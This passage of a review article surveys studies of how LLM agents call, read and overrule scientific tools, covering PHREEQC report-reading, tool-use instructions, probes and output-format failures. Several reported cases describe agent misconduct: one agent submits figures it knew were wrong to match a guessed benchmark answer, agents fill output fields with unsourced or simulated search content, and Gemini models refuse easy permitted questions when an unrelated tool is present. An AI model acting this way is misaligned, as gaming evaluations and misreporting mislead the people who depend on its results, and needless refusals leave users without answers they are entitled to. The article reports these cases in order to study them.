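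Most of these cases are easy to see in the log, which shows a rejected or interrupted call followed by an answer that no successful calculation produced. Incomplete data is harder to detect because the log can look normal. If a compound search returns 100 of 2,000 matches and the agent names the lightest one, that name will be in the tool's output, but a lighter compound may be among the 1,900 missing matches. Someone reading the log can catch the error only if the tool reports how many matches it left out.

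### Leaving the result unread

An agent can call a tool successfully and still not read the main result. *Same Simulation, Different Evidence* (Zhang, Chundur and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed study of this. It uses PHREEQC, a program that simulates the chemistry of water and the minerals and gases in contact with it. Agents were given 158 four-option questions about simulation results, such as the pH after adding an acid. For each question, the agent had to write the input, run the simulation and choose an answer.

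The questions need the simulator. The wrong options for a numerical question typically differ from the right one only in the last digit, so a good estimate isn't enough. Without PHREEQC, no model scored above 46.2%, and always choosing the most common answer letter would have scored 32.9%. The team started with 200 questions, re-ran them all, and removed 42 that had errors, missing information or unstable answers.

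PHREEQC writes its results to a report that can exceed 800,000 characters. Many agent programs save output this long to a file so that it doesn't fill the model's context. Zhang and colleagues compared pasting up to 100,000 characters of the report into the conversation with saving the report and giving the agent a table of contents with line numbers.

When the report was saved to a file, GPT-5.4 opened none of it in 42% of runs, GPT-5.1 in 53% and GPT-5.2 in 60%, compared with about 10% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. The GPT models mostly answered from a second file instead, which held the same results with more digits. PHREEQC lets users request a file containing only the quantities they choose, and the agents had usually requested one in their input.

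Those extra digits caused many of the errors. One question was about the pH after adding sulfuric acid to pure water. The report listed 2.751, which was one of the options, and the agent's own file listed 2.75065. GPT-5.1 read its own file and chose 2.750. In one typical run, the model wrote that 2.75065 "rounds to 2.750". When rounding gave the right option and cutting off the extra digits gave a wrong one, GPT-5.2 chose the wrong one in 26 of 35 cases, GPT-5.1 in 19 of 27, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in one of 35.

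#### Build, exposure and closure

PHREEQC always gives the same output for the same input. The team could therefore re-run all 11,007 simulations and find where each agent lost the answer. For the 137 questions with numerical answers, they measured three rates:

- **Build** is the share of runs in which the agent's simulation produced the right value.
- **Exposure** is the share of those runs in which the agent saw the value, in either file.
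- **Closure** is the share of runs with the value in view in which the agent chose the right answer.

Multiplying the three rates gives the share of runs in which the agent computed the value, saw it and used it. For GPT-5.2 with a saved report, this is 0.625 × 0.907 × 0.824, or about 47%. With a pasted report, the share is about 60%. Accuracy is higher than these shares because agents sometimes guess correctly without seeing the value.

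The table also includes two instructions the team tested on the agent, one to answer from the report and one to round properly. All figures are percentages. Accuracy and the share of unopened reports cover all 158 questions.

| Model | How the agent got the report | Report unopened | Build | Exposure | Closure | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | Pasted | 0 | 73.7 | 96.0 | 99.0 | 76.6 |
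| GPT-5.4 | Saved | 41.8 | 80.0 | 91.2 | 89.0 | 73.4 |
| GPT-5.4 | Saved, told to use the report | 0 | 78.5 | 96.7 | 99.0 | 81.6 |
| GPT-5.2 | Pasted | 0 | 65.0 | 96.6 | 95.3 | 67.7 |
| GPT-5.2 | Saved | 60.3 | 62.5 | 90.7 | 82.4 | 58.0 |
| GPT-5.2 | Saved, told to round | 55.1 | 66.4 | 89.0 | 81.5 | 59.5 |
| GPT-5.2 | Saved, told to use the report | 0 | 63.1 | 95.4 | 98.8 | 66.8 |
| GPT-5.1 | Pasted | 0 | 52.6 | 98.6 | 94.4 | 65.8 |
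| GPT-5.1 | Saved | 53.0 | 54.5 | 85.3 | 85.3 | 55.5 |
| GPT-5.1 | Saved, told to round | 45.9 | 56.9 | 84.6 | 81.8 | 56.6 |
| GPT-5.1 | Saved, told to use the report | 1.6 | 50.7 | 92.1 | 99.2 | 61.7 |

GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 ran correct simulations about as often in both arrangements. They lost accuracy with saved reports because they saw the right value less often and used it less well when they did. GPT-5.4 had the same problem, but it also ran more correct simulations with saved reports, which made up for part of the loss. Counting further runs not in the table, its accuracy was about the same in both arrangements, so a developer who looked only at accuracy might miss the problem.

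Accuracy varies from run to run, so Zhang and colleagues did a more controlled test with GPT-5.2. On each of 131 questions, they stopped the agent after its first successful simulation, then continued from that point with the report either pasted or saved. Over three repeats, it answered 71.2% correctly with pasted reports and 61.8% with saved ones. Both conditions used the same simulation for each question, so the difference came from how the agent received the report.

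#### Telling the agent which file to use

The successful instruction told agents that the report held the authoritative values, at the same precision as the answer options, and that they should read the relevant section and not answer from their own files. Agents then almost always opened the report, and closure rose to about 99%. The rounding instruction told agents to round to the nearest value rather than truncate, but they still chose the truncated number in about seven of ten such cases.

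This is good evidence that the choice of file caused the closure loss. It is weaker evidence about how to word an instruction, because the team tried only one version of each. The successful version named the report, gave a reason to prefer it and warned against the alternative, and any one of these might have been enough. The effect on accuracy is also less certain than the effect on reading. GPT-5.2 gained 8.8 points over its average in the table, but only 3.5 over a fresh run the team made for comparison.

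A much smaller result from another field supports the same conclusion. In *Practical Assessment of Agentic Systems in Acoustics* (2026), an agent could take its thresholds from a curated table or a corrupted one. When the instructions named the curated table first, the agent used it in all 30 runs.

Developers can also avoid the problem without an instruction. Zhang and colleagues pasted the report when it fitted within 100,000 characters and saved it otherwise. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 then left the report unopened in at most about 5% of runs, and closure rose to 95% or more.

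#### How much an unread report matters

A difference of 0.001 in pH has little practical importance, since an ordinary pH meter can't measure it. It determined which answer was correct in these questions because the options included both 2.750 and 2.751. When GPT-5.4 answered the same kind of question without options, it didn't open the report for 97 of 145 questions. It got 57% of those right, compared with 65% when it had read some of the report, which isn't a large difference for so few questions.

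The other losses are more worrying. Sometimes the agent's own file contained a different quantity from the one in the question, such as the logarithm of an activity, and the agent used it to answer. GPT-5.1 still loses 8.5 points with saved reports even if every shortened number is counted as correct.

The GPT models ran at default settings, and the study didn't test whether more reasoning would make them open the report. Newer models may also behave differently. This failure is easy to find in a log, which shows that the simulation succeeded and the program created the report, but no line of the report entered the agent's context before it answered.

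An experienced PHREEQC user answered 60 of 75 questions correctly, chose a wrong option on two, and declined to answer the other 13 because no option matched the simulation or information was missing. The agents could not decline.

### Overruling a result

In the last kind of failure, the agent has the tool's result but gives a different answer. This happened in the Crucible run where an agent ranked a structure first even though a tool had reported that its formula was wrong. AGAPI's altered superconducting temperatures may be another example.

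Agents also ignore their own conclusions. In seven of Crucible's design tasks, no molecule can meet the constraints, and the correct response is to say so. The 14 models submitted a molecule in 90 of 98 attempts. In some cases the agent had already written that a constraint "cannot be satisfied". Liu and colleagues don't say how many, so some of the 90 may come from agents that never realised the task was impossible.

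One agent discarded a correct result to match its guess at the benchmark's answer. GLM-5.3-Flash had to measure how far a small molecule moved relative to a protein during a simulation. It found that the protein was split across the edge of the simulated box, repaired this, and measured a movement of at most 0.23 nanometres. But it suspected that the benchmark's answer had been calculated without the repair, so it submitted the uncorrected figures, which went up to 2.27 nanometres.

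In another case, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash was identifying the crystals in a powder from an X-ray pattern. It concluded from its own fits that calcium hydrogen phosphate was absent, but it included the compound in its answer anyway because it expected that product from the starting materials it had assumed.

An agent can lose a good result by copying it incorrectly. GLM-5.3 found ten synthesis routes for a target molecule, and all ten passed the benchmark's validity check. It then retyped them instead of submitting the file, misplaced a bracket, and scored zero because the grader couldn't parse the answer.

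An agent may also miss an error that the tool's result reveals. Qwen3.8-Flash-Next wrote the wrong SMILES for 2,6-dimethylmorpholine, a molecule that contains oxygen. The tool returned the formula C₇H₁₅N, which has no oxygen, but the agent used the structure anyway.

To measure how often agents recover from this sort of mistake, Gurram secretly changed one detail in their first tool call, such as the city or the patient number. The changed calls still looked valid. In runs where every call went through without an error, the share of wrong answers rose from 26% to 71%. It was rare for an agent to notice that the result was for the wrong city or patient and repeat the call. A log check can catch this by comparing the input the tool received with the user's request.

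A program can detect when an agent overrules a tool by comparing the tool's value with the final answer. Soni's rule flagged answers that lacked the expected value, but it also flagged some that had only reworded the result, so Soni added two language-model judges. Adding the judges raised the measured share of proper tool use from 81% to 86% for Grok-4.3, the best model.

But a mismatch isn't always an error. In one Crucible task, DeepSeek-V4-Pro had to predict the energy change when a molecule moves from gas into water. A DFT calculation gave −0.54 kcal/mol, and a second method that needs less computation gave −5.54. The agent estimated about −5.6 from the vapour pressure and solubility it remembered, so it chose the second method's value. The measured value was −5.73.

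The same model was also right to overrule a tool that scored possible structures against a mass spectrum. The tool slightly preferred one candidate, but the agent chose another because one peak matched the loss of a side chain from that structure. In a third task, GLM-5.3 had to predict when a compound would leave a chromatography column. Its calibration tool's lowest-error model predicted 3.06 minutes. A compound with a similar structure had taken 3.34 minutes, so GLM-5.3 raised its estimate to 3.9. The measured time was 3.70 minutes, close enough for the estimate to pass.

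In all three successes, the agent overruled an approximate method because of specific evidence, whereas the agent that kept a structure with the wrong formula had no such evidence. Liu and colleagues selected these cases to illustrate the benchmark, so they can't show how often overruling a tool helps. But they suggest that a reviewer should check what the agent overruled and what evidence it had, rather than count every disagreement with a tool as a failure.

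## What happens when instructions require, discourage or forbid the tool?

Developers who find that an agent skips useful calls, or makes needless ones, usually start by rewriting the prompt. This takes little effort and works on closed models. But the same instruction applies to every question, while the need for a tool varies. "Always use the calculator" helps when the agent has to multiply two twelve-digit numbers, but it also triggers an unnecessary call for 20 + 20. An instruction can improve the agent's choices only if the model adapts it to each question.

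Sun and colleagues built the When2Tool benchmark to test whether models do this. It has 18 simulated environments, each with its own tools, and covers three kinds of uncertainty: whether the model can compute the answer, whether it knows the answer, and whether it can follow a procedure without error, such as working out what code prints. None of the environments is about chemistry, though an occasional question touches on it, such as one about the symbol for tin. Fifteen environments require a single step, and the other three require three steps, each using the result of the one before.

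Every environment has easy, medium and hard tasks. In history, for example, an easy task is to say when people first landed on the Moon, and a hard one is to give the date of an invented treaty that exists only in the tool's database. Without the tools, six models averaged 69.4% on the easy tasks, 54.4% on the medium ones and 15.5% on the hard ones, so they could not reliably solve even the easy tasks on their own.

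The tests covered four Qwen3 models, with 1.7 to 32 billion parameters, and two Llama models, with 8 and 70 billion. Each model did the tasks under five conditions: it was told that tool use was mandatory, given no instruction, told to use tools "only if necessary", told that tools were expensive and to "use sparingly", or told "do not use any tools". The tools stayed available even when the instruction forbade them.

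### Discouraging calls

With no instruction, the models made between about 2,100 and 4,400 calls on the 2,250 single-step test tasks. Llama-3.3-70B averaged two calls per easy task. The table shows how three of the instructions changed accuracy (in percentage points) and calls per task, averaged over the six models.

| Instruction | Easy: accuracy | Easy: calls | Hard: accuracy | Hard: calls | All: accuracy | All: calls |
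|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only if necessary | −0.3 | −0.09 | −1.9 | −0.04 | −1.0 | −0.06 |
| Use sparingly | −6.3 | −0.55 | −11.1 | −0.35 | −8.4 | −0.46 |
| Do not use any tools | −18.1 | −0.72 | −41.4 | −0.69 | −28.7 | −0.71 |

Telling models to use the tool "only if necessary" made almost no difference, except for Qwen3-4B. Qwen3-14B, for example, went from 2,211 calls to 2,175, while Qwen3-4B went from 2,118 to 1,852 and lost 3.5 points of accuracy. A careful developer might well choose this instruction, but it leaves the model to decide when the tool is necessary, which it was already doing.

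"Use sparingly" had a real effect, and it removed useful calls along with needless ones. Sun and colleagues measure the damage as the accuracy lost for each call saved:

$$\text{cost per saved call} = \frac{\text{accuracy lost (points)}}{\text{reduction in calls per task}}$$

For each tool call it dropped, Qwen3-4B lost 17.3 points on easy tasks, 24.1 on medium ones and 42.4 on hard ones. The per-call loss was larger on hard tasks than on medium ones because the model lost about 20 points on both but dropped only about half a call per hard task, compared with 0.86 per medium task.

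This ratio is misleading when an instruction hardly changes the number of calls. On hard tasks, it averages 44.4 for "only if necessary", which looks worse than the 31.5 for "use sparingly", even though "only if necessary" lowered accuracy by less than two points.

The averages also hide large differences between models. When told to use tools sparingly, Qwen3-14B halved its calls and its accuracy fell from 93.7% to 77.3%. Qwen3-32B made a fifth fewer calls and lost only 0.8 points. Both Llama models became slightly more accurate, and Llama-3.3-70B rose from 83.1% to 84.2% while making about a fifth fewer calls. Sun and colleagues' conclusion that discouraging tool use cuts calls indiscriminately fits the three smaller Qwen models well, but is too strong for Qwen3-32B and the two Llama models.

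### Tasks with several steps

The results for the chained tasks cover all five instructions. Each cell gives the percentage of correct answers, with the total number of calls on 450 tasks in parentheses.

| Model | Mandatory | No instruction | Only if necessary | Use sparingly | Do not use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 28.8 (1,438) | 21.2 (1,180) | 23.3 (1,230) | 41.3 (397) | 26.7 (108) |
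| Qwen3-4B | 76.1 (2,002) | 82.1 (1,719) | 84.3 (1,390) | 83.6 (83) | 75.9 (13) |
| Qwen3-14B | 88.0 (1,787) | 87.5 (1,503) | 87.0 (1,495) | 74.4 (496) | 67.4 (384) |
| Qwen3-32B | 89.4 (1,797) | 88.9 (1,634) | 85.4 (1,586) | 87.6 (832) | 70.1 (58) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 42.4 (1,288) | 40.2 (1,005) | 40.1 (1,017) | 41.3 (595) | 34.3 (639) |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 77.8 (1,243) | 62.4 (985) | 60.9 (793) | 67.6 (347) | 36.7 (385) |

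Requiring tools raised Llama-3.3-70B's accuracy by 15 points. Without this instruction, the model made only about two calls per three-step task, so it had probably been skipping calls it needed. The same instruction lowered Qwen3-4B's accuracy by six points. That model could evidently do most of these tasks without tools, because it scored 83.6% with 83 calls and 82.1% with 1,719.

Qwen3-1.7B did nearly twice as well when told to use tools sparingly, which suggests that long chains of calls confused it. Tools made it do worse on many of these tasks, and discouraging their use is the right policy for a model like that. No single instruction was best for all six models, and a developer couldn't have picked the best one for each model from its size or family.

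### Forbidding a call and removing the tool

Telling the models "Do not use any tools" removed only a little over half of the calls on single-step tasks, and Qwen3-32B still made 451 calls. On the chained tasks, the two Llama models made slightly more calls when told not to use tools than when told to use them sparingly, yet they were much less accurate.

One likely reason is that the prompt still describes the tools and shows how to call them. Gong and colleagues found that the call template alone can almost determine whether Qwen3-8B begins with a call. An instruction forbidding calls has to counteract this effect. Removing the tools also removes their descriptions, and the program has nothing to run even if the model still writes a call.

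Across the test tasks in all 18 environments, the models averaged roughly 58% when told not to use tools and 46% when they had none. The second figure may cover a slightly different set of tasks, but much of the gap probably comes from tool calls that models made despite the instruction. Removing the tools is therefore a better way to measure what a model can do from parametric knowledge than telling it not to use them. *Beyond Benchmark Accuracy* (2026), a study of chemical prediction, compares direct prediction without tools to prediction with tool results on the same questions. This comparison measures what the tools contribute, but not how a model would respond to being told not to use them.

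The distinction matters when a tool call has real-world effects. If a model is only told in writing not to use a synthesis robot, the robot is still connected and the model may call it.

### Making the model reason first

Sun and colleagues also told the models to reason, before acting, about whether they needed a tool, which helped some of the Qwen models. With the "use sparingly" instruction, Qwen3-14B's loss of accuracy fell from 16.4 points to 8.2, with almost the same number of tool calls. When the instruction to reason first was the only one given, it raised Qwen3-1.7B from 21.2% to 55.7% on the chained tasks.

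Both Llama models almost completely stopped using tools. On the single-step tasks, Llama-3.1-8B fell from 79.5% to 31.2% and made two calls in 2,250 tasks. Llama-3.3-70B fell from 83.1% to 47.9% and made none. The models wrote that they were going to call a tool but did not produce a valid call, so the drop in tool use was not a choice to answer without tools.

Requiring tools did not restore tool calls when Llama-3.3-70B had to reason first. The model scored 42.4% under the mandatory instruction, its worst result, and 54.8% under "do not use any tools", its best, and made no calls in either case. Presumably it was more likely to attempt an answer when the prompt forbade tools, and more likely to stop after announcing a call when the prompt required one.

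### Reading need from the model's internal states

If neither instructions nor written reasoning makes the model choose well, the developer can try to make the choice for it. Like Wu and colleagues, Sun and colleagues trained a classifier to predict from a model's hidden states whether the model would need a tool. They trained it on 900 tasks, using the hidden states at the last token of the prompt. The classifier is a linear probe, which computes a weighted sum of the numbers in those states and converts it into a probability.

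On new tasks, the probe's AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) was between 0.89 and 0.96, depending on the model. The AUROC is the chance that the probe gives a higher probability to a random task that needs a tool than to a random task that doesn't. Guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect ranking 1.

Among tasks of the same difficulty level, the probe's AUROC was still between 0.83 and 0.96, which suggests that it doesn't only separate easy tasks from hard ones, as the classifiers that Cheng and colleagues trained might. The probe also worked about as well when its training data left out two of the five environments in each category, so its performance is less likely to come entirely from detecting types of task that the model nearly always fails, such as computing a hash.

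Ke, Yin and colleagues (2026) reran the probe on Qwen3-4B in *A Few Neurons Reveal When LLMs Misuse Tools* and got an AUROC of 0.880, below the 0.948 that Sun and colleagues report for their version of the model. The detector introduced in *A Few Neurons* reached 0.934 on the same benchmark while reading 151 numbers from inside the model instead of 94,720.

#### Probe&Prefill

Sun and colleagues turned the probe into a method called Probe&Prefill, which works in three steps:

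1. The model reads the prompt as usual, and the program extracts its hidden states.
2. The probe estimates the probability that the task needs a tool, and the program compares it with a threshold.
3. The program writes the first sentence of the model's reply. Below the threshold, the sentence is "I can solve this directly without using a tool." Above it, the sentence is "I need to use a tool for this question."

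The model continues from that sentence but can still do the opposite. The probe adds less than a millisecond. The developer can move the threshold to get more or fewer tool calls, which is hard to do by rewording a prompt.

With Probe&Prefill's threshold at 0.5, the six models made 38% fewer tool calls on average and lost 1.7 points of accuracy. The instruction "use sparingly" reduced calls by about as much, but accuracy fell by 8.4 points. The difference was largest on hard tasks, where accuracy fell by 0.8 points with Probe&Prefill and by 11.1 with the instruction.

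As before, the average covers very different results:

| Model | No instruction | Probe&Prefill |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 89.2 (2,118) | 88.5 (1,309) |
| Qwen3-14B | 93.7 (2,211) | 92.4 (1,227) |
| Qwen3-32B | 94.1 (2,404) | 90.1 (1,155) |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 83.1 (4,377) | 88.3 (2,871) |

Llama-3.1-8B, which isn't in the table, lost 9.8 points. Just asking that model to use tools sparingly worked much better, giving 81.4% accuracy with 2,868 calls, compared with 69.7% with 2,381 calls.

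The prefilled sentence seems to have caused much of that loss. Llama-3.1-8B scored only 69.2% at the lowest threshold tested, where the program should usually write that a tool is needed. The score rose to 79.9% when the program instead started the reply with the opening characters of a call. So this model may have trouble producing a valid call after any ordinary text. That would also help explain why reasoning first was so damaging, although Sun and colleagues didn't test this directly.

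On the chained tasks, Probe&Prefill helped both Llama models by making them call tools more. With a threshold of 0.3, Llama-3.3-70B made 82% more calls, and its score rose from 62.4% to 80.3%. On a separate set of web-search questions, the method cut searches by up to 56% without lowering accuracy.

Ke and colleagues go further and change the model's internal activations, but only when their detectors predict a mistake. Across six models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters, the rate of tool calls when no suitable tool existed fell from 13.1% to 2.6%, and the rate of correct calls when a tool was required rose from 68.9% to 83.1%. Neither method works on closed models.

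### When a required call never happens

A developer can require a tool call in the prompt, in the program's settings or in both, and the model may still not make one. *Constraint Tax in Open-Weight LLMs* (Li, Zhang and Lv, 2026) describes a case caused by the output format. Li and colleagues noticed that an agent in their company's production system stopped searching the web when it also had to return its answer as JSON, a structured text format that other programs can read. They then tested six open models of 20 to 397 billion parameters, and GPT-5.4-mini, on business research tasks that need outside information.

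All seven models called tools in every run when no format was set. With the JSON format switched on, GPT-5.4-mini still called them every time, but the six open models never did. Li and colleagues tried telling the model to call a tool, either in the user's message or in the system prompt, and also tried the program setting that requires at least one call, but the call rate stayed at 0% in each case. Each model had only five runs per condition, but a change from 100% to 0% in all six open models is unlikely to be due to chance.

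The team traced the failure to the software that runs the model. To guarantee valid JSON, the server blocks every token that would break the format, whatever probability the model gives it. Qwen models begin a tool call with a tag in angle brackets. The server blocked the opening bracket at all three output positions the team checked, so the model couldn't start a call. Further training on up to 6,000 examples of tool use made no difference because the block applies after the model has assigned its probabilities. The team traced this only for the Qwen format, and the other models may have failed for a slightly different reason.

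The models filled in the required fields anyway. One wrote "Simulated Web Search Results" where the buyer's background should have gone, so a reader could at least see the problem. Another set a field to show that a search was needed, but no search took place. Other answers contained plausible content with no source.

Li and colleagues fixed the problem by running the model twice, first with tools and no required format, then with the required format and no tools. The tool-call rate returned to 100%, and every answer was valid JSON. A chemistry agent that has to return a structure and a predicted yield as JSON, for example, could run into the same fault on a similar server, and rewording its prompt would not help.

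#### Calling the wrong function

*Interface-Induced Trajectory Censoring* (Wang and Sang, 2026) tested Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B on 100 programming problems. The prompt required the model to check its code with a tool called run_tests. The model was free to call the tool but never did, and it didn't seem to understand what the tool was.

In 52 cases the model wrote something like a call, but always to the function that the problem had asked it to write, such as check_password_strength. Its final code passed on 15 problems. Wang and Sang then added a warning, with an example of the wrong call next to the right one. The model wrote call-like text in 64 cases but still never called run_tests, and its code passed on 13 problems. Wang and Sang no longer have the exact file for the first mandatory prompt, so nobody can repeat that test word for word.

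Llama-3.1-8B made the same mistake on 23 of the 100 problems when the prompt made the tool optional. Adding a warning to the tool description left 22 wrong calls, and telling the model to write out its reasoning first raised the number to 59. A strict setting that forces calls to match the declared format cut wrong calls from 22 to none, and the number of problems passed rose from 44 to 61. As with the JSON answers, the server restricts the model's output, but this restriction allows the call that the developer wants.

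#### Calls that the program doesn't recognise

A model can also call the tool as instructed without the program detecting the call. Programs detect calls by their format, and Wang and Sang found that one commonly documented configuration requires a format that Qwen2.5-Coder models don't use. With the 32-billion-parameter version, the server reported no calls on 100 problems, although about 80 of the outputs contained one. On a standard test of simple function calls, the 7-billion-parameter version scored 0.00 with this configuration and 0.96 with one that matched the model's format.

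They also trained the 7-billion-parameter model by reinforcement learning with a prompt that required the tool. The model wrote what looked like a proper call in 8,689 outputs, but the program ran only ten of these calls. After the team replaced the component that recognises calls, the program ran 16,844 calls. But performance on new problems didn't improve. The model solved 427 of 542 after training with the repaired program and 430 after training with the broken one.

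A call rate of zero under a mandatory instruction is therefore hard to interpret without the model's raw output. The model may have ignored the instruction, called the wrong function, or written a valid call that the program discarded, and only the first is a problem with how the model responds to instructions.

### Does a prohibition spill over?

Many prompts contain a narrower prohibition, such as telling the model not to call a tool that doesn't fit the request. This may also make the model less likely to call tools that do fit. Ke and colleagues report this effect in Qwen3-4B, which they tested with three styles of system prompt: a neutral one, a short "guarded" one, and an emphatic "directive" one with a "MUST NOT call" clause.

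They counted unwanted calls on requests that had no suitable tool available, and missed calls on requests that required one. The figures are percentages. In thinking mode, the model writes out its reasoning before it responds.

| Prompt | Unwanted calls | Missed calls | Unwanted calls, thinking | Missed calls, thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guarded | 34.4 | 2.8 | 1.9 | 15.7 |
| Neutral | 29.7 | 17.3 | 0.7 | 19.1 |
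| Directive | 26.0 | 13.8 | 0.4 | 20.2 |

When the model ran without thinking, the directive prompt produced the fewest unwanted calls, but the model missed 13.8% of the calls it should have made, compared with 2.8% under the guarded prompt. Ke and colleagues attribute the difference to the model also following the "MUST NOT call" clause in cases where the tool applies.

This is plausible, but the model missed even more calls with the neutral prompt (17.3%) than with the directive one, which makes it less convincing. If the clause suppressed useful calls, one would expect the model to miss more of them with the prompt that contains it than with a neutral prompt. Something in the guarded prompt may instead have encouraged calls, which would also explain why it led to the most unwanted ones. Settling this would require adding and removing the clause while keeping the rest of the prompt the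 same, preferably with more than one small model.

Thinking had a much larger effect than the choice of prompt. It nearly eliminated unwanted calls under all three prompts, but the model missed 16% to 20% of the calls it needed. That would be a bad trade for a chemistry agent whose tools all suit its questions, because it would rarely have an unsuitable tool to call.

### The missing chemistry experiment

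No published chemistry study seems to give agents the same questions and vary only whether the prompt requires, discourages or forbids a tool call. There also seem to be no such studies in other sciences or on the frontier models of 2026. ChemCrow's developers told it to favour tools in every experiment, so its results can't be used to measure the effect of that instruction.

*Can Agents Price a Reaction?* (2026) offers indirect evidence by relating the number of tool calls to accuracy when agents work out what the chemicals for a reaction would cost. Models that hardly called the tools scored close to zero, so requiring calls might help them if they could follow the instruction. But most of the frontier models made more calls in their failed runs than in their successful ones. The extra calls didn't necessarily cause the failures, since an agent that is stuck will keep searching, but the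 pattern suggests that telling those models to use tools more would not fix much.

The closest to a direct test is the PHREEQC study by Zhang and colleagues, which involved reading a simulator's report after a successful call. A line about the simulator in the agent's system prompt discouraged further reading when the program pasted the report into the conversation, but required the agent to read the report when the program saved it to a file. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that this difference in wording may account for part of the difference in how much the agents read.

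The GPT models often didn't open the saved report, even though their instructions required them to read further. The instruction that named the report as the authoritative source was much more effective for these models than a general requirement to read.

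## Can a tool stop a model from answering what it already knows?

Like instructions, the list of available tools can affect how a model answers, even when nothing in the prompt tells the model to use or avoid those tools. Some models stop answering easy questions when they have a tool that doesn't suit the question.

Paturi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026), in *When Tools Get in the Way*, measured how often this happens. They wrote 500 pairs of questions across ten subjects, with one tool per subject. The basic chemistry tool looks up chemical properties. In one chemistry pair, the first question asks for the boiling point of benzene, which the tool is meant to look up, and the second asks for the electrical charge of a neutron. The tool is useless for the second question, but a model hardly needs help to answer that a neutron has no charge.

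Each of six models went through every pair under four conditions:

1. The benzene question with the lookup available, to check that the model can use the tool when it needs it.
2. The neutron question with no tool.
3. The neutron question with the lookup available.
4. The neutron question with the lookup available, right after the benzene question in the same conversation.

The neutron question is worded the same way with and without the lookup tool. If a model answers it without the tool but fails when the tool is available, the cause is either the tool's presence or chance.

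### How many answers the models lost

Without a tool, the six models correctly answered 2,945 (98.2%) of 3,000 easy questions (those like the neutron question). When they had the unneeded tool, they got 63.5% right. The table shows each model's accuracy on the easy questions. The last column shows how often it called the unneeded tool when there was no earlier conversation.

| Model | No tool | Unneeded tool | Unneeded tool, after an earlier tool question | Called the unneeded tool |
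|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 99.4 | 23.4 | 39.0 | 7.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 99.6 | 59.4 | 56.0 | 19.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 99.8 | 65.6 | 63.2 | 26.0 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 95.8 | 94.6 | 94.4 | 2.4 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 99.6 | 100.0 | 99.2 | 16.0 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 94.8 | 38.0 | 65.2 | 76.0 |

Needless calls can't explain most of Flash-Lite's failures. It called the tool on 39 of the 500 questions but got 383 wrong, so it failed at least 344 without calling it. By the same calculation, Gemini 2.5 Flash failed at least 106 of its 203 without a call, but for Gemini 2.5 Pro the minimum is only 42 of 172. Grok called the tool on 80 questions and still answered all 500 correctly, so a needless call doesn't always lead to a wrong answer.

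The score records only whether an answer was right, so it doesn't separate refusals from wrong answers. But Flash-Lite gave almost all of these facts correctly when it had no tool, so most of its failures with the tool were presumably refusals.

Llama seems to have had a different problem, probably in how it used the tool or reported the result. It called the tool on 76% of the easy questions, so every one of its failures there could have involved a call. On the questions that needed the tool, it called the tool every time but got only 35% right. Without Llama, the average still falls from 98.8% to 68.6%, so the main finding doesn't depend on it.

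The prompt format may partly explain Llama's failures. Meta's *Llama 3.3* documentation page gives a sample prompt with instructions to make one or more function calls and, if no function fits, to "point it out". A model that followed these strictly would never answer the neutron question. In *Improve chat template for function calling*, a proposed fix for a Llama template, a user complains that the model nearly always responds with a call when it has tools. The template includes a request for "a JSON for a function call". If Llama received similar wording in the study, many of its failures may have come from following instructions.

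A model can also abandon an answer it remembers after calling a tool. *Can Small Agents Collaborate to Beat a Single Large Language Model?* (2026) describes cases in which a search returned nothing and the model replaced a correct answer from memory with "insufficient information". This could explain some of the failures in which Llama or Gemini 2.5 Pro did call the tool.

### After an earlier tool call

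The two worst-affected models did better right after handling a question that needed the tool. Llama gained 27 points and Flash-Lite gained 16, while Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro each lost two or three.

Paturi and colleagues also tracked individual questions. The models lost 1,056 answers when the tool became available, and recovered 410 of them after the earlier tool question. After that question, they also lost 232 answers that they had kept when the tool became available. The researchers conclude that a model's total can barely change while many individual answers do.

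The earlier conversation may not have caused all the changes, because each model answered each question only once per condition. A model that answers about 60% of questions when it has a tool might succeed on a somewhat different 60% each time, even with an identical prompt. The large gains for Llama and Flash-Lite are hard to explain by chance, but the smaller shifts for Flash and Pro could be partly noise.

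### Basic chemistry and the other subjects

Chemistry was one of the less affected subjects. With the unneeded tool available, the six models' median score was 85% in basic chemistry, 91% in measurement and 90% in politics and civics, but 38% in geography and 37% in indefinite integration.

The median does not show how poorly the worst models did. In every subject, including chemistry, the best model answered all 50 easy questions, while the worst answered at most 52% of them.

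The study tested one narrow tool at a time, so it doesn't show what would happen with a large toolkit such as ChemToolAgent's 29 tools. Refusals probably don't explain that agent's lower exam scores with tools, since most of the errors a chemist reviewed were faulty reasoning.

### Does the model take the tool's scope as a limit?

Paturi and colleagues suggest that some models treat the tool's scope as a limit on what they may answer, so that a model with a weather lookup behaves as if it were only a weather service. The wording of some refusals supports this. Without a tool, Flash-Lite correctly identified an anemometer, an instrument that measures wind speed. With the weather lookup available, it replied that it could only provide weather information.

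Developers had complained about the same behaviour in older Gemini models. In the forum post *Google Gemini not provides response if tools are given*, Gemini 1.0 Pro named the US president until the developer added a function that multiplies two numbers, after which it replied that the available tools "lack the desired functionality". In *Need help understanding function calling mixed with prompts answered without functions*, William_Blackburn describes giving Gemini 2.0 Flash a salary calculator and asking it to define "entangle". The model replied that it was designed to calculate salaries and refused, but it gave the definition when told to ignore the tools. Its refusals often stopped after one successful salary calculation, much like Flash-Lite's partial recovery. These are anecdotes, and another forum member found that the same model could choose between answering and calling a function.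 The reason a model gives for refusing also may not be the real cause.

The second piece of evidence is that the models lost the most answers in subjects where the tool's function is closest to the easy question. The study's example is a tool for definite integrals paired with questions about indefinite ones. This evidence is less convincing, because the study didn't quantify closeness and the subject of measurement is a clear counterexample. "How many metres are in one kilometre?" is about as close to a unit converter's function as a question can get, yet measurement had the highest median of any subject. The converter could also answer that question, which breaks the study's rule that the tool must be no use for the easy questions.

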